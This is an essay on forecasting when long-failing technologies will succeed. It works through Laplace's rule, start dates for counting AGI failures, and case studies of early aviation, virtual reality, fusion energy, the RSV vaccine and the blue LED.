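Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, carried on with money from the United States government. He had flown an unpiloted steam-driven model for more than half a mile in 1896. He considered motors powered by rubber, gunpowder, compressed air and carbonic acid gas as well as steam, according to the memoir that his assistant Charles Manly completed after Langley's death. The petrol engine that Manly developed for him produced about 52 horsepower and weighed about 4 pounds per horsepower, roughly a quarter of the Wrights' figure. It was the best aircraft engine in the world, but the aircraft it powered never flew. Langley's team catapulted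 it over the Potomac with Manly aboard on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and both times it went straight into the river, as Now I Know's *A Million Years, Give or Take* recounts. Manly was unhurt.

Two days after the first crash, the *New York Times* argued in an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly" that evolution might need a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into an easy flier, or ten thousand if the bird had no wings. Mathematicians and mechanics might therefore produce a working machine in one to ten million years. On 10 December, in a second editorial quoted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011), the paper advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money on airships. The Wrights flew a week later, which was 69 days after the first editorial, as EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019) points out.

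People often cite the October editorial as a warning against arguing from past failure, but its million-year estimate came from a bad comparison with evolution, not from the record of attempts. Under the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, two thousand years of failure would have implied a 50 per cent chance of success within the next two thousand years, and about a 1 in 2,000 chance within a year. If the count starts with Maxim's machine in 1894, the nine years of failure imply a 10 per cent chance within a year. The newspaper was right about Langley's machine, which flew only after Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later, and then only barely, according to Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong*.

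### What the Wrights added

The Wrights needed a way to balance and steer, reliable figures for lift, and time in the air. Their pilot balanced the aircraft by twisting the wings, which set the two sides at different angles to the wind. Lilienthal had balanced by shifting his weight, but that becomes less effective as the wings get larger, while the force from twisting them grows with their size.

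The Wright brothers' first gliders flew badly because the published tables of air pressure were wrong. According to those tables, the 1900 glider should have carried a man at an angle of 3 degrees in a wind of about 21 miles an hour, but it needed nearly 20 degrees in a 25-mile wind. They almost doubled the wing area in 1901, but the lift again fell far short. They then stopped trusting other people's data, built two testing devices and measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides with a new machine, about half as many as Lilienthal had made in five years, and flew in winds of up to 36 miles an hour.

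The Wrights turned to the engine and propellers only after that. Their propellers converted 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, which by their estimate was about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed. With propellers as inefficient as Maxim's or Langley's, the Wrights would have needed about 16 horsepower instead of 12, which would have meant an engine some 60 pounds heavier. That would have been a serious burden for them, though not for anyone with Langley's engine.

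On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds and covering 852 feet. They still had not fully mastered control. In 1904 and 1905 their aircraft sometimes rolled over sideways in a turn, whatever the pilot did.

The lack of a suitable engine explains why nobody flew before about 1890, but the failures between 1894 and 1903 came mainly from poor control and weak structures. It was physically possible to solve the control problem earlier, since a glider needs no engine. Few people before Lilienthal had seriously worked on it, so the long record of failure included hardly any evidence about how hard it was. The Wrights went from their first glider to their first powered flight in about three years.

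A threshold can also depend on other parts of the design. In early flight, whether an engine was light enough depended partly on the aeroplane's wings and propellers. Maxim got off the ground with poor propellers by using enormous power, while the Wrights needed little power because they had better wings and propellers.

### Virtual reality and smartphones

In his essay *Timing Technology*, Gwern Branwen argues that forecasters often correctly predict what people will build but badly misjudge when. For example, people had the idea of virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and displays were good enough for a usable headset. Jaron Lanier, one of the field's pioneers, recalls companies' expensive attempts at consumer products that the public never saw. He blames their failure on the cost of components, especially sensors, displays and batteries. Early systems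 needed an external magnetic, ultrasonic or optical reference to track the position of the wearer's head. Later headsets could do this with a camera and computing that would once have been far too expensive.

A virtual-reality company could do little to improve the components it needed and depended on other industries to pay for those improvements. Its failures were therefore almost no evidence of whether people would want a good headset.

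The same is true of smartphones and video calls. In 1989 the founders of General Magic imagined a networked world of small touchscreen devices, but smartphones didn't take off until the mid-2000s, and Apple and Google made most of the money. Videophones appeared at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and failed to replace the telephone. A popular explanation was that people didn't want to be seen when they answered a call, but the failure could also be explained by the poor quality of the videophones. Only a good videophone could show which explanation was right, and by 2012 Branwen's aunt was using her phone for video calls with a daughter half a continent away.

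Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, says that someone could have built his headset, the Rift, for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in 2008, but nobody was paying attention. Oculus presented the Rift to the public in 2012. If Luckey is right, missing components explain the failures only up to about 2007, and the next four or five years were wasted. He has an obvious interest in saying that his company lacked competitors rather than parts, and a parts list leaves out the work of making a headset comfortable and writing software for it. But his account is plausible, because earlier failures had driven most companies out of the field.

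The quiet years in a gap like this should hardly lower the estimate, because they are not failed attempts. But success may not follow quickly when the last ingredient arrives, because the people who would notice it have left the field.

Because of this uncertainty, Branwen thinks repeated failure is a reason to try an idea less often, but never a reason to abandon a good one completely. In the two-armed bandit, the risky arm is permanently good or bad, so a player who has seen enough failures should give it up for ever. In a "restless" bandit, the arms can change without warning, so the player should retry a failed one from time to time.

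### When to start counting failures in AI

Davidson's model also needs a date from which to count failures. He calls it the regime start-time and defines it as a date before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. He mainly uses 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. He also considers 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable; 1945, when the first digital computer was built; and about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. The table gives his probability of AGI by 2036, assuming one trial per calendar year and one virtual success.

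| First-trial probability | Count from 2000 | From 1956 | From 1945 | From 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 11% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 removes 44 failures. This raises an optimist's forecast, from 20 to 43 per cent under Laplace's rule, but makes no visible difference to the forecast of someone who started at 1 in 1,000.

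The start date matters more when trials are measured by the amount of research, because the field has grown fast and a later start removes more failures. Starting in 2000 raises Davidson's central estimate from 8 to 10 per cent and his high estimate from 15 to 25 per cent. In his overall forecast, he gives the 2000 start date no weight in the low estimate, 15 per cent in the central one and 80 per cent in the high one.

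These comparisons keep the first-trial probability fixed when the start date moves, though a forecaster may have reason to change it. Suppose she accepts the 25 per cent chance of AGI within a century of 1956 that underlies Davidson's 1 in 300, but believes that success was impossible before 2000. The whole 25 per cent must then fall between 2000 and 2056, which requires a first-trial probability of about 1 in 169. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036, given failure up to 2020, from 4.8 to 7.8 per cent. A forecaster who concludes instead that the field started 44 years late would keep 1 in 300 and the 4.8 per cent forecast.

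Nobody knows whether computing power comparable to the brain's is necessary. A better method might need less, but developing a system takes much more computing than running it for a moment. Davidson also considers a stricter requirement: enough computing to run a brain-sized system for two weeks while its developers fix its faults. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, this comes to about 10²¹ operations. The versions of his model that start counting shortly before GPT-3 use this requirement. He doesn't literally believe this hypothesis, but it shows how far the start date can move when a forecaster changes one assumption about what was missing.

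### Telling a missing ingredient from an excuse

This flexibility is a weakness, because anyone can blame a failure on a missing ingredient. An inventor of perpetual motion could blame friction and wait for better bearings. If he names a new ingredient after each failure, no record of failure can count against him. Sceptics can also misuse the idea. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalls that the astronomer Simon Newcomb thought it as good as proven that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air.

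A claim about a missing ingredient is more credible if somebody made it before the ingredient arrived. Wilbur Wright named balance and steering as the remaining obstacle more than two years before the first powered flight. People working in virtual reality had known for decades that headsets were too heavy, expensive and slow to respond, and had too narrow a field of view. Luckey suggests that researchers seldom said so in print because nobody wants to publish a paper concluding that their field should shut down for twenty years. So a lack of published warnings is weak evidence that nothing was missing.

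But people often name the wrong ingredient in advance. In 1869 Scientific American accepted that engines could be light enough and concluded that nobody would fly until someone discovered a material as strong and light as a goose quill. The Wrights flew with wood, wire and cloth. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie wrote that nineteenth-century hardware had doomed Charles Babbage's work on mechanical computers. Yet Michie also reported fair agreement among AI researchers that hardware was not the chief obstacle in their own field. Branwen estimates that those researchers had less than a millionth of the computing power they needed.

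It also helps if people can measure the ingredient and say how much of it the goal requires. They can compare an engine's pounds per horsepower with the weight an aeroplane has to lift, and a headset's delay with what a wearer will tolerate. "A better theory" has no such threshold, so nobody can tell when it has arrived, and a forecaster can keep blaming each new failure on its absence.

If a missing ingredient was holding people back, attempts should improve when it arrives, even if they still fail. Maxim's machine left the ground once he had an engine with enough power for its weight. The Wrights' glides became longer and safer once they had accurate data and a movable rudder. If attempts don't improve after an ingredient arrives, it was probably not the main obstacle, or not the only one.

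If attempts keep failing after the missing ingredient arrives, a forecaster should suspect that something else is missing too. Suppose that in 1894 someone thought there was an even chance that flight had lacked only a light engine, and that if so, each further year had a 10 per cent chance of success. After nine more years of failure, they should have been 72 per cent sure that something else was needed. Something else was missing for most of those years. But by the autumn of 1902 the Wrights had found most of it, working on a remote beach in North Carolina, and few people knew. An outsider who correctly infers that something was missing can therefore still be too pessimistic about the next year.

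People can also believe an ingredient is missing when it isn't. Guglielmo Marconi seemed likely to fail when he tried to send a radio signal across the Atlantic in 1901, because radio waves travel in straight lines and the Earth is curved. He succeeded because a then-undiscovered layer of electrically charged gas in the upper atmosphere reflects the waves back down.

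## Measured progress short of success

Some failed attempts come much closer than others, and a forecaster who records each one only as a failure loses that information. Suppose two fields each need a score of 1,000 to succeed, and each has failed ten times. In the first field, scores doubled with every attempt, from 1 to 512, while in the second they stayed between 1 and 2. Laplace's rule gives both fields a 1 in 12 chance on the eleventh attempt. But the second field's chance is close to zero, while the first field's is roughly even if the doubling continues, because its next score should be about 1,024.

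Knowing that all ten attempts failed adds little to the first forecast, because on that trend none of them could have reached 1,000. It is more useful to check whether each score kept up with the trend. If the eleventh attempt scored 900, it would still fail, but the twelfth would then be very likely to succeed. An eleventh score of 300 would cast doubt on the trend.

If a score grows at a steady rate g, the time left before it reaches the goal is

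ln(goal / current score) / g

This works only if the growth continues and the score tracks the distance to the goal. Both conditions have failed in research on controlled fusion, which has one of the longest series of scores in any field.

### Fusion's triple product

Most fusion projects aim to join deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot, and enough of it has to stay hot for long enough. The British engineer John Lawson worked out these conditions in 1955. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) derive them step by step in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

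Each reaction gives about a fifth of its energy to a charged helium nucleus, which can stay in the fuel and heat it. A neutron carries off the rest. The fuel also loses energy as radiation. The heating and the radiation both rise with the square of the fuel's density, so which is larger depends only on temperature. Below about 50 million degrees, the fuel radiates more energy than it gets from the helium. Above that, the fuel can keep itself hot if its density multiplied by its energy confinement time is large enough. The confinement time is roughly how long the fuel would take to lose its heat if the heating stopped. Fuel that heats itself faster than it loses energy has met the Lawson criterion for ignition.

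Multiplying density, temperature and confinement time gives a single score, the triple product. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) collects the published values. All the machines in this table except ZETA are tokamaks, which hold the fuel in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field.

| Machine | Year | Triple product (10¹⁸ keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| ZETA | 1957 | 0.0009 |
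| T-3 | 1969 | 0.02 |
| TFR | 1974 | 1.3 |
| Alcator A | 1978 | 24 |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 120 |
| JET | 1991 | 610 |
| TFTR | 1995 | 790 |
| JET | 2021 | 220 |
| SPARC (projected) | 2027 | about 6,200 |
| ITER (projected) | 2039 | 7,400 |

Between 1969 and 1995 the record rose almost 40,000-fold, doubling about every 20 months. A forecaster who extended that trend in 1995 would have expected the record to reach the level projected for ITER, an international tokamak in France, by about 2000. But no tokamak has beaten the 1995 record since. The trend had depended on a better machine every few years, and the next one has been far slower and more expensive to build.

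The triple product record has been flat since 1995, but those thirty years were not a series of failed attempts to beat it. The operators of JET, a European tokamak in England, ran it on deuterium and tritium again in 2021 and 2023 to get longer pulses and test operating methods for ITER. They released 59 and then 69 megajoules (MJ) in single experiments, more than any machine had before, without trying for a higher triple product. The flat record therefore shows that the next step was hard to fund and build, but it is weak evidence that the physics had stopped improving.

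### Ignition with lasers

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses lasers to crush a small capsule of fuel, which burns before it can fly apart. Its main measure of progress is gain, the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy that reaches the target. A gain above one had been the project's goal since 2009, according to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026).

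| Shot | Laser energy in (MJ) | Fusion energy out (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 1.9 | 0.017 | 0.01 |
| August 2017 | 1.7 | 0.053 | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| September 2022 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.59 |
| December 2022 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

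At the National Ignition Facility, success came sooner than the trend implied. The energy released by fusion had risen tenfold in the seven years to February 2021 and had to rise another elevenfold to match the energy delivered by the laser. At the same pace, that would have taken until late 2028. But in August 2021 the centre of the fuel ignited and the burn began to spread into the fuel around it, and sixteen months later a shot released more energy than the laser delivered. The shot of September 2022, eleven weeks before that success, had done slightly worse than the one a year earlier and would have counted as another failure.

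By April 2025, eight NIF shots had exceeded a gain of one. That June, a team led by Los Alamos released 2.4 MJ with a different target (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach*, 2025). In March 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) still listed 8.6 MJ as the record yield.

Scientists have therefore reached the long-sought goal of releasing more fusion energy in a controlled experiment than the lasers deliver to the target. Nobody has done the equivalent with magnets, where the best tokamak result is JET's gain of 0.63 in 1997. Nobody has built a fusion power station either. NIF's record shot released about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy, and Notebookcheck points out that the facility as a whole still uses more energy than it produces. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power needs a gain of at least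 about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers.

### The power plants in late 2026

The company closest to a gain above one with magnets is probably Commonwealth Fusion Systems of Massachusetts. Shankland (2026) predicts on the company's own blog that its SPARC tokamak will be the second machine of any kind to do so (*Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). The company aims to switch SPARC on in 2027 (Cadena 3, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión*). At the end of July its chief executive said the machine was about 80 per cent complete, but he gave no new completion date (Power Magazine, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). A 400-megawatt power station in Virginia is supposed to follow in the 2030s.

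Other developers have announced dates too. Helion Energy says it will supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Proxima Fusion aims for net energy in the early 2030s, as UA.News' *Proxima aims to be first to launch pilot fusion plant* reports. China plans for a tokamak called BEST to break even around 2030, with commercial power by 2050. Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) notes that many such dates are developers' targets that nobody independent has checked. Experts also disagree about how soon fusion could be commercial, according to Trabish's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (2026).

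### How a measure misleads

A higher triple product does not always mean a higher gain. The American tokamak TFTR's record shot in 1995 had a gain of only 0.16. JET's shot in 1997 had a triple product about 40 per cent lower but a gain four times as high. TFTR reached its record partly by heating its fuel to around 500 million degrees, well above the range in which a higher triple product reliably brings more energy. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, has reached a triple product at which a tokamak would break even, but its fuel reached only about 30 million degrees, too cold for ignition at any density. Wurzel and Hsu therefore advise readers to check the temperature behind any claim about the triple product.

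The triple product also stopped tracking progress at NIF. A shot in August 2017 reached 1.7 × 10²² and one in August 2021 reached 1.6 × 10²², but the second released about 25 times as much energy. Fuel that ignites flies apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time used in the formula, so the best shots have lower triple products than some weaker ones. Wurzel and Hsu now end NIF's triple-product series at August 2021 and use gain instead.

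Gain leaves out the electricity that runs the lasers or magnets, the cost of the machine and how often it can work. Lawson thought a gain of 2 would be enough for a useful reactor. NIF has reached twice that gain, but in February 2026 its director reported that damage to its optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy (Brunton, 2026, in *National Ignition Facility Update*). Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of three equally important requirements, along with economics and social acceptance. They note that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower scores so far because the companies expect those designs to be cheaper or more socially acceptable.

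Records set by different machines can also make a field look more advanced than it is. The Chinese tokamak EAST kept its fuel confined for 1,066 seconds in January 2025, and France's WEST reached 1,337 seconds soon afterwards. But EAST's best published triple product is about 1 per cent of TFTR's. According to Fusion for Energy, no machine yet combines high performance with the duration and repeatability that a power station needs.

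The hardest problem to allow for is that nobody knows how large the last step is. People can plot a trend only for what they have already tried, and nobody has tried to run a fusion plant for a year or sell its electricity at a profit. SPARC's 80 per cent figure has a similar weakness because it measures only construction. In April, CNN's *This company says nuclear fusion could finally power the grid and soon* put the figure at 75 per cent, and at the pace since then the company would finish building in the second half of 2027. But a finished machine can take years to reach its goal, and NIF took thirteen.

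### Do failures improve later attempts?

A rising score shows that attempts are improving, but not whether the failures caused the improvement. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) studied this question in three large sets of repeated attempts.

| Attempts | Period | Size | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health | 1985–2015 | 776,721 applications by 139,091 researchers | Funding |
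| Start-ups with venture capital | 1970–2016 | 58,111 companies, 253,579 people | A stock-market listing or high-value sale within five years of the first investment |
| Terrorist attacks | 1970–2017 | 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations | At least one death |

In all three sets, the last failure before a success was better than the first, though for start-ups the difference could easily be chance. If success were only luck, there should be no such improvement. Runs of failure were also longer than luck would produce, whereas they should be shorter if people simply learned from every failure.

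Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which every attempt has many components, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. For each component, a person either reuses the best version from a fixed number of recent attempts or makes a new one, which takes time and may be better or worse. The better the old version, the more likely they are to keep it. People who look back over too few attempts keep losing their good versions and stop improving. People who look back over enough attempts keep improving, and they get faster because they have less to redo. In one typical setting of the model, someone who remembers only the last attempt stagnates, while someone who remembers the last two keeps improving.

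The data fit the model's main prediction. The gaps between failures shrank as failures accumulated among those who eventually succeeded, but not among those who had given up for at least five years. The groups performed equally well on their first attempts, but their timing already differed by the second. Given one researcher from each group, a simple formula using only the timing of their first three failures could identify the one who later succeeded about 70 per cent of the time.

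By contrast, those who gave up had failed about as many times in a row as those who later succeeded. This supports giving more weight to how attempts change than to how many have failed.

In the model, the chance of success per month stays roughly constant despite the improvement, even for those who will eventually succeed. The gaps between attempts shorten, but each attempt's chance of success falls at about the same rate, because later attempts change fewer components. If the tenth gap is 40 per cent as long as the first, the tenth attempt is also about 40 per cent as likely to succeed as the first. The chance per month also stays roughly constant for a reachable goal in the constant-chance model.

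Some work on technology resembles these cases. NIF's record shot in April 2025 reused a target design that had released 5 MJ in February. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) attributes the better result to a higher-quality target and improved delivery of the laser energy. The Wright brothers also kept what worked from one glider to the next.

But the study is a poor guide to when a whole technology will succeed. Its goals were all known to be possible, since agencies fund grants every year, whereas a technology may have no past successes. Its model also leaves out learning from other people's failures. A researcher who ignores past attempts may never get a grant, but a field can still advance if someone else uses the helpful parts of those attempts. Longer gaps between attempts can also be a sign of progress when the attempts get bigger. SPARC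 is due thirty years after JET's best result. Such a gap would suggest stagnation in a grant applicant, but much of it here is the time needed to pay for and build a more powerful machine.

### Combining failure and progress

A forecaster can start with the record of failure and then adjust for progress. Suppose she wants to estimate the chance that a tokamak exceeds a gain of one by the end of 2030, and the chance that a fusion plant sells electricity by then. If she counts from ZETA in 1957, both goals will have gone unreached for about 70 years by the end of 2026. For the next four years, the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives each goal a chance of 4/(70 + 4), or 5.4 per cent.

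She next estimates how likely the situation in late 2026 would be if the goal were going to be reached by 2030, and how likely it would be if not. She then uses Bayes' rule to combine these two likelihoods with the starting estimate. The figures in the middle columns are illustrative guesses.

| Goal by the end of 2030 | From failure alone | Chance of the 2026 evidence if the goal will be reached | If it will not | Combined estimate |
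|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tokamak with a gain above one | 5.4% | 90% | 10% | 34% |
| A fusion plant selling electricity | 5.4% | 10% | 50% | 1.1% |

Fusion has a 70-year history of failure, but the forecasts for two of its goals for 2030 differ greatly. A tokamak could plausibly exceed a gain of one by then because SPARC, a suitable machine, is nearly ready, as it should be by now. A plant is much less likely to be selling electricity by 2030, since somebody should already have shown that a machine can produce more electricity than it uses, and nobody has.

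The 10 per cent in the first row is the least certain guess, because it depends on how often a nearly finished machine is late or performs worse than expected. It should take account of the delays at ITER and NIF's long wait for ignition, but not the 70 years without success, which the starting estimate already includes. Raising the guess to 30 per cent lowers the combined estimate from 34 to 15 per cent, and cutting it to 3 per cent raises the combined estimate to 63 per cent. If the guess stayed at 10 per cent but the record of failure were only 35 years, the combined estimate would be 51 per cent.

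## Vaccines and blue light: long failures that ended and one that has not

Nobody can check a forecast about fusion power yet, but the long searches for a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus and for an efficient blue light-emitting diode (LED) have both succeeded. We can therefore ask what a forecaster could have known five years before each success. The search for an HIV vaccine has gone on for decades without success, so we can use it as a comparison. If something that preceded the two successes has also happened in HIV research, it isn't enough to show that success is near.

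### The RSV vaccine

Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) infects almost every child before the age of two and is a major cause of pneumonia in babies. Researchers identified it in 1956. Ten years later, doctors in the United States tested a vaccine made from virus killed with formalin, and it made the disease worse. About 80 per cent of the vaccinated infants who then caught RSV went into hospital, and two died. The hospital admission rate was 16 times that among children who had received a different vaccine, according to *The Optimal Concentration of Formaldehyde is Key to Stabilizing the Pre-Fusion Conformation*.

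This made later trials in infants much harder to justify. Killikelly, Kanekiyo and Graham (2016), in *Pre-fusion F is absent on the surface of formalin-inactivated respiratory syncytial virus*, partly blame the resulting regulatory hurdles for the lack of a vaccine fifty years later. Researchers kept running trials, though, and *Maternal Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV) Vaccination* describes mixed results from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. A live vaccine injected into children under two in 1979 and 1980 did not prevent infection. A vaccine made from a purified viral protein, tested in 1997 on infants with a chronic lung disease, seemed safe and possibly protective.

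*Respiratory syncytial virus* (Brüssow, 2025) recounts how ready-made antibodies protected babies from RSV before a vaccine could. In 1998 American regulators approved palivizumab, the first monoclonal antibody against RSV, for babies at high risk. Its molecules are identical and all attack the F protein, which the virus uses to fuse with human cells. Palivizumab's success showed that antibodies against this one protein could protect a baby, but researchers still had no vaccine that made the body produce enough of them.

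The difficulty was that the F protein has two shapes. It is compact before the virus fuses with a cell and stretched out afterwards, and the most powerful antibodies recognise only the compact form. The protein flips easily into the stretched form, so researchers who purified it, or killed the virus with formalin, tended to end up with that form. In 2013 a team led by scientists at the US National Institutes of Health worked out the structure of the compact form, and later that year altered the protein to keep it compact. Killikelly and colleagues then showed that formalin-killed virus carries mostly the stretched form, whereas live virus carries both.

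Most of the failures before 2013 are therefore weak evidence about what a vaccine with the right form of the protein could do. But the explanation is incomplete, because *All Eyes on the Prefusion-Stabilized F Construct* notes that scientists still don't fully understand how the 1960s vaccine caused harm.

As late as September 2022, *An Optimized FI-RSV Vaccine Effectively Protects Cotton Rats and BALB/c Mice* stated that no RSV vaccine was available, although numerous candidates were in trials or preclinical studies. In May 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration approved two, both for people aged 60 and over, GSK's on 3 May and Pfizer's on 31 May. In a trial of about 25,000 people, GSK's vaccine reduced RSV disease of the lower airways by 83 per cent. Pfizer's, in a trial of about 34,000, reduced illness with at least two lower-airway symptoms by 67 per cent and illness with at least three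 by 86 per cent. In August the agency also approved Pfizer's vaccine for pregnant women, who pass their antibodies to the child. It had cut severe RSV illness in the first three months of life by 82 per cent.

Both companies used the pre-fusion protein. After decades of failure, they succeeded within a month of each other, most likely because both had been missing this protein.

But these vaccines do not meet the 1966 goal of vaccinating infants themselves. In December 2024 the Food and Drug Administration disclosed that it had halted trials of several RSV vaccines in young children, because babies who received Moderna's candidates had suffered more severe RSV illness than those who received a placebo. Moderna's candidates also used the pre-fusion protein. A forecaster who thought the 2013 structure was the last thing needed for a vaccine would have been right about older adults but, at least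 up to that point, wrong about infants.

### The blue LED

An LED contains two layers of semiconductor. The n-type layer has spare electrons, and the p-type layer has gaps, called holes, that electrons can fill. When an electron drops into a hole, it can give off light. The material determines how much energy the electron loses, and that energy determines the light's colour. Researchers had a red LED in 1962 and a green one in 1968. Blue light needs a material in which electrons lose more energy, and such materials were very hard to grow as clean crystals and to make p-type.

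The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Efficient blue light-emitting diodes leading to bright and energy-saving white light sources* (2014), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, describes two abandoned efforts to make light sources from gallium nitride. Researchers at Philips considered it for lighting in the late 1950s, but they could make only a powder of tiny crystals and turned to another material. After others learned to grow it as a film on sapphire, Jacques Pankove and colleagues built a blue LED in 1971, but it had no p-type layer and was very dim. Akasaki's *Fascinated Journeys into Blue Light* (2014) counts 4 papers on gallium nitride in 1969 and 34 in 1975, followed by a decline that lasted until 1985.

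Researchers gave up on gallium nitride because they could neither grow good crystals nor produce p-type material. Theorists had also argued that p-type gallium nitride was impossible, since every impurity atom added to create a hole would cause a defect that cancelled it. Some of the reasons were unrelated to physics. Semiconductor Engineering's *Who Really Invented the Blue LED* reports that the American electronics company RCA cancelled its blue LED project while the company was collapsing. The Japanese firm Matsushita also dropped its project, and Isamu Akasaki, who had worked on it, moved to Nagoya University in 1981 to continue.

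Most researchers still pursuing blue light chose zinc selenide, for good reasons. The spacing of its atoms differs by only about 0.3 per cent from that of the gallium arsenide on which it grows, compared with 16 per cent for gallium nitride on sapphire. Nakamura (2014), in *Background Story of the Invention of Efficient Blue InGaN Light Emitting Diodes*, recalls that zinc selenide crystals had fewer than a thousand line-shaped defects per square centimetre, the level that specialists thought an efficient and durable LED required, while gallium nitride had about a billion. At a Japanese physics conference in 1992, about 500 people attended the sessions on zinc selenide and about five attended those on gallium nitride, which other researchers were saying had "no future". Three of the five were Akasaki, Hiroshi Amano and Shuji Nakamura, who later shared the Nobel Prize.

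*Growth of GaN on Sapphire via Low-Temperature Deposited Buffer Layer* (Amano, 2014) describes Amano's almost two years of failed attempts as a student in Akasaki's laboratory. In February 1985 he wanted to put a layer of aluminium nitride under the gallium nitride, but his equipment couldn't reach the 1,200 °C that a good layer seemed to need. He remembered a colleague's remark about seeding crystals and deposited a very thin layer at a lower temperature. The film on top was so clear that he thought he had forgotten to add the gallium. When he presented later results in 1987, four people were in the room, including him and Akasaki.

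In 1989 Amano, Akasaki and colleagues added magnesium to these better crystals, treated them with an electron beam and obtained p-type gallium nitride. In 1992 Nakamura, at the small chemical company Nichia, found that hydrogen from the gas in which the crystals grew had bonded to the magnesium and disabled it, and that heating alone could drive the hydrogen off. Contamination was largely responsible for what theorists had taken for a law of nature. That same year Nakamura and his colleague Takashi Mukai grew good films of indium gallium nitride, which can confine electrons and holes in a thin layer where they meet more often.

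The usual measure of progress, the percentage of electrons passing through the device that produce light outside it, hardly moved until the end.

| Year | Blue LED | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Akasaki's group, no p-type layer | 0.12% |
| 1991 | Nakamura, p-type and n-type gallium nitride | 0.18% |
| 1992 | Akasaki's group, with aluminium gallium nitride (blue and ultraviolet) | 1.5% |
| 1993 | Nakamura, first with indium gallium nitride | 0.22% |
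| 1994 | Nakamura, first commercial version | 2.7% |
| 1995 | Nakamura, with a much thinner light-emitting layer | 9.1% |

On 20 October 1993, the company Toyoda Gosei announced a blue LED with no p-type layer and an output of 70 microwatts. Forty-one days later, Nichia announced a blue LED with an output of 1,500 microwatts.

Pankove wrote in 1973 that the field needed unstrained single crystals and a way to add plenty of the right impurity for p-type material. His list, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences quotes, covered the main advances of 1985 and 1989, but it wasn't complete. Nakamura argues that gallium nitride alone would never have made an efficient blue LED and that the indium layer mattered at least as much. He has a stake in this claim because he made the first good indium layer, but his figures support it. His 1991 LED, which had no indium, produced 42 microwatts. The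 indium layer also shines brightly despite a billion defects per square centimetre. This is one of its most useful properties, and nobody could have planned on it. In 2014 Nakamura still called the reason a mystery.

### Five years before each success

A forecaster who counted only the years since the first attempt would have been fairly pessimistic both times. In May 2018, 52 years after the formalin vaccine, the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gave a 9 per cent chance of an RSV vaccine within five years. In November 1988, 17 years after Pankove's device, it gave a 23 per cent chance of an efficient blue LED within five years, or 15 per cent if the count starts with the work at Philips. Those are reasonable estimates for someone who knows nothing else, and two famous successes can't show that they were too low.

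Someone who knew the science could have been much more confident about RSV. By 2018 palivizumab had protected babies for twenty years, researchers had locked the F protein in the right shape, known as pre-fusion, and they could explain why the formalin vaccine had failed to produce good antibodies. The main evidence on the other side was a 2016 trial in which the American company Novavax tested an F-protein vaccine on nearly 12,000 older adults without success. A count of failures would include this trial, but Novavax had not locked its protein in the pre-fusion shape, so the result was weak evidence about vaccines that used the locked protein. If the forecaster had restarted the count in 2013, the same formula would have given a 50 per cent chance by 2023.

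The blue LED was harder to foresee. In late 1988 researchers had completed only one of the two items on Pankove's list, theorists still thought the other was impossible, and efficiency had been stuck at about 0.1 per cent for 17 years. The only visible progress was in the crystals, where Amano's buffer layer had reduced the number of unwanted free electrons more than a hundredfold. This mattered because those electrons would have swamped any holes, but a forecaster had to know to watch this number. Measuring research effort would not have helped, since nearly all the researchers were working on zinc selenide instead.

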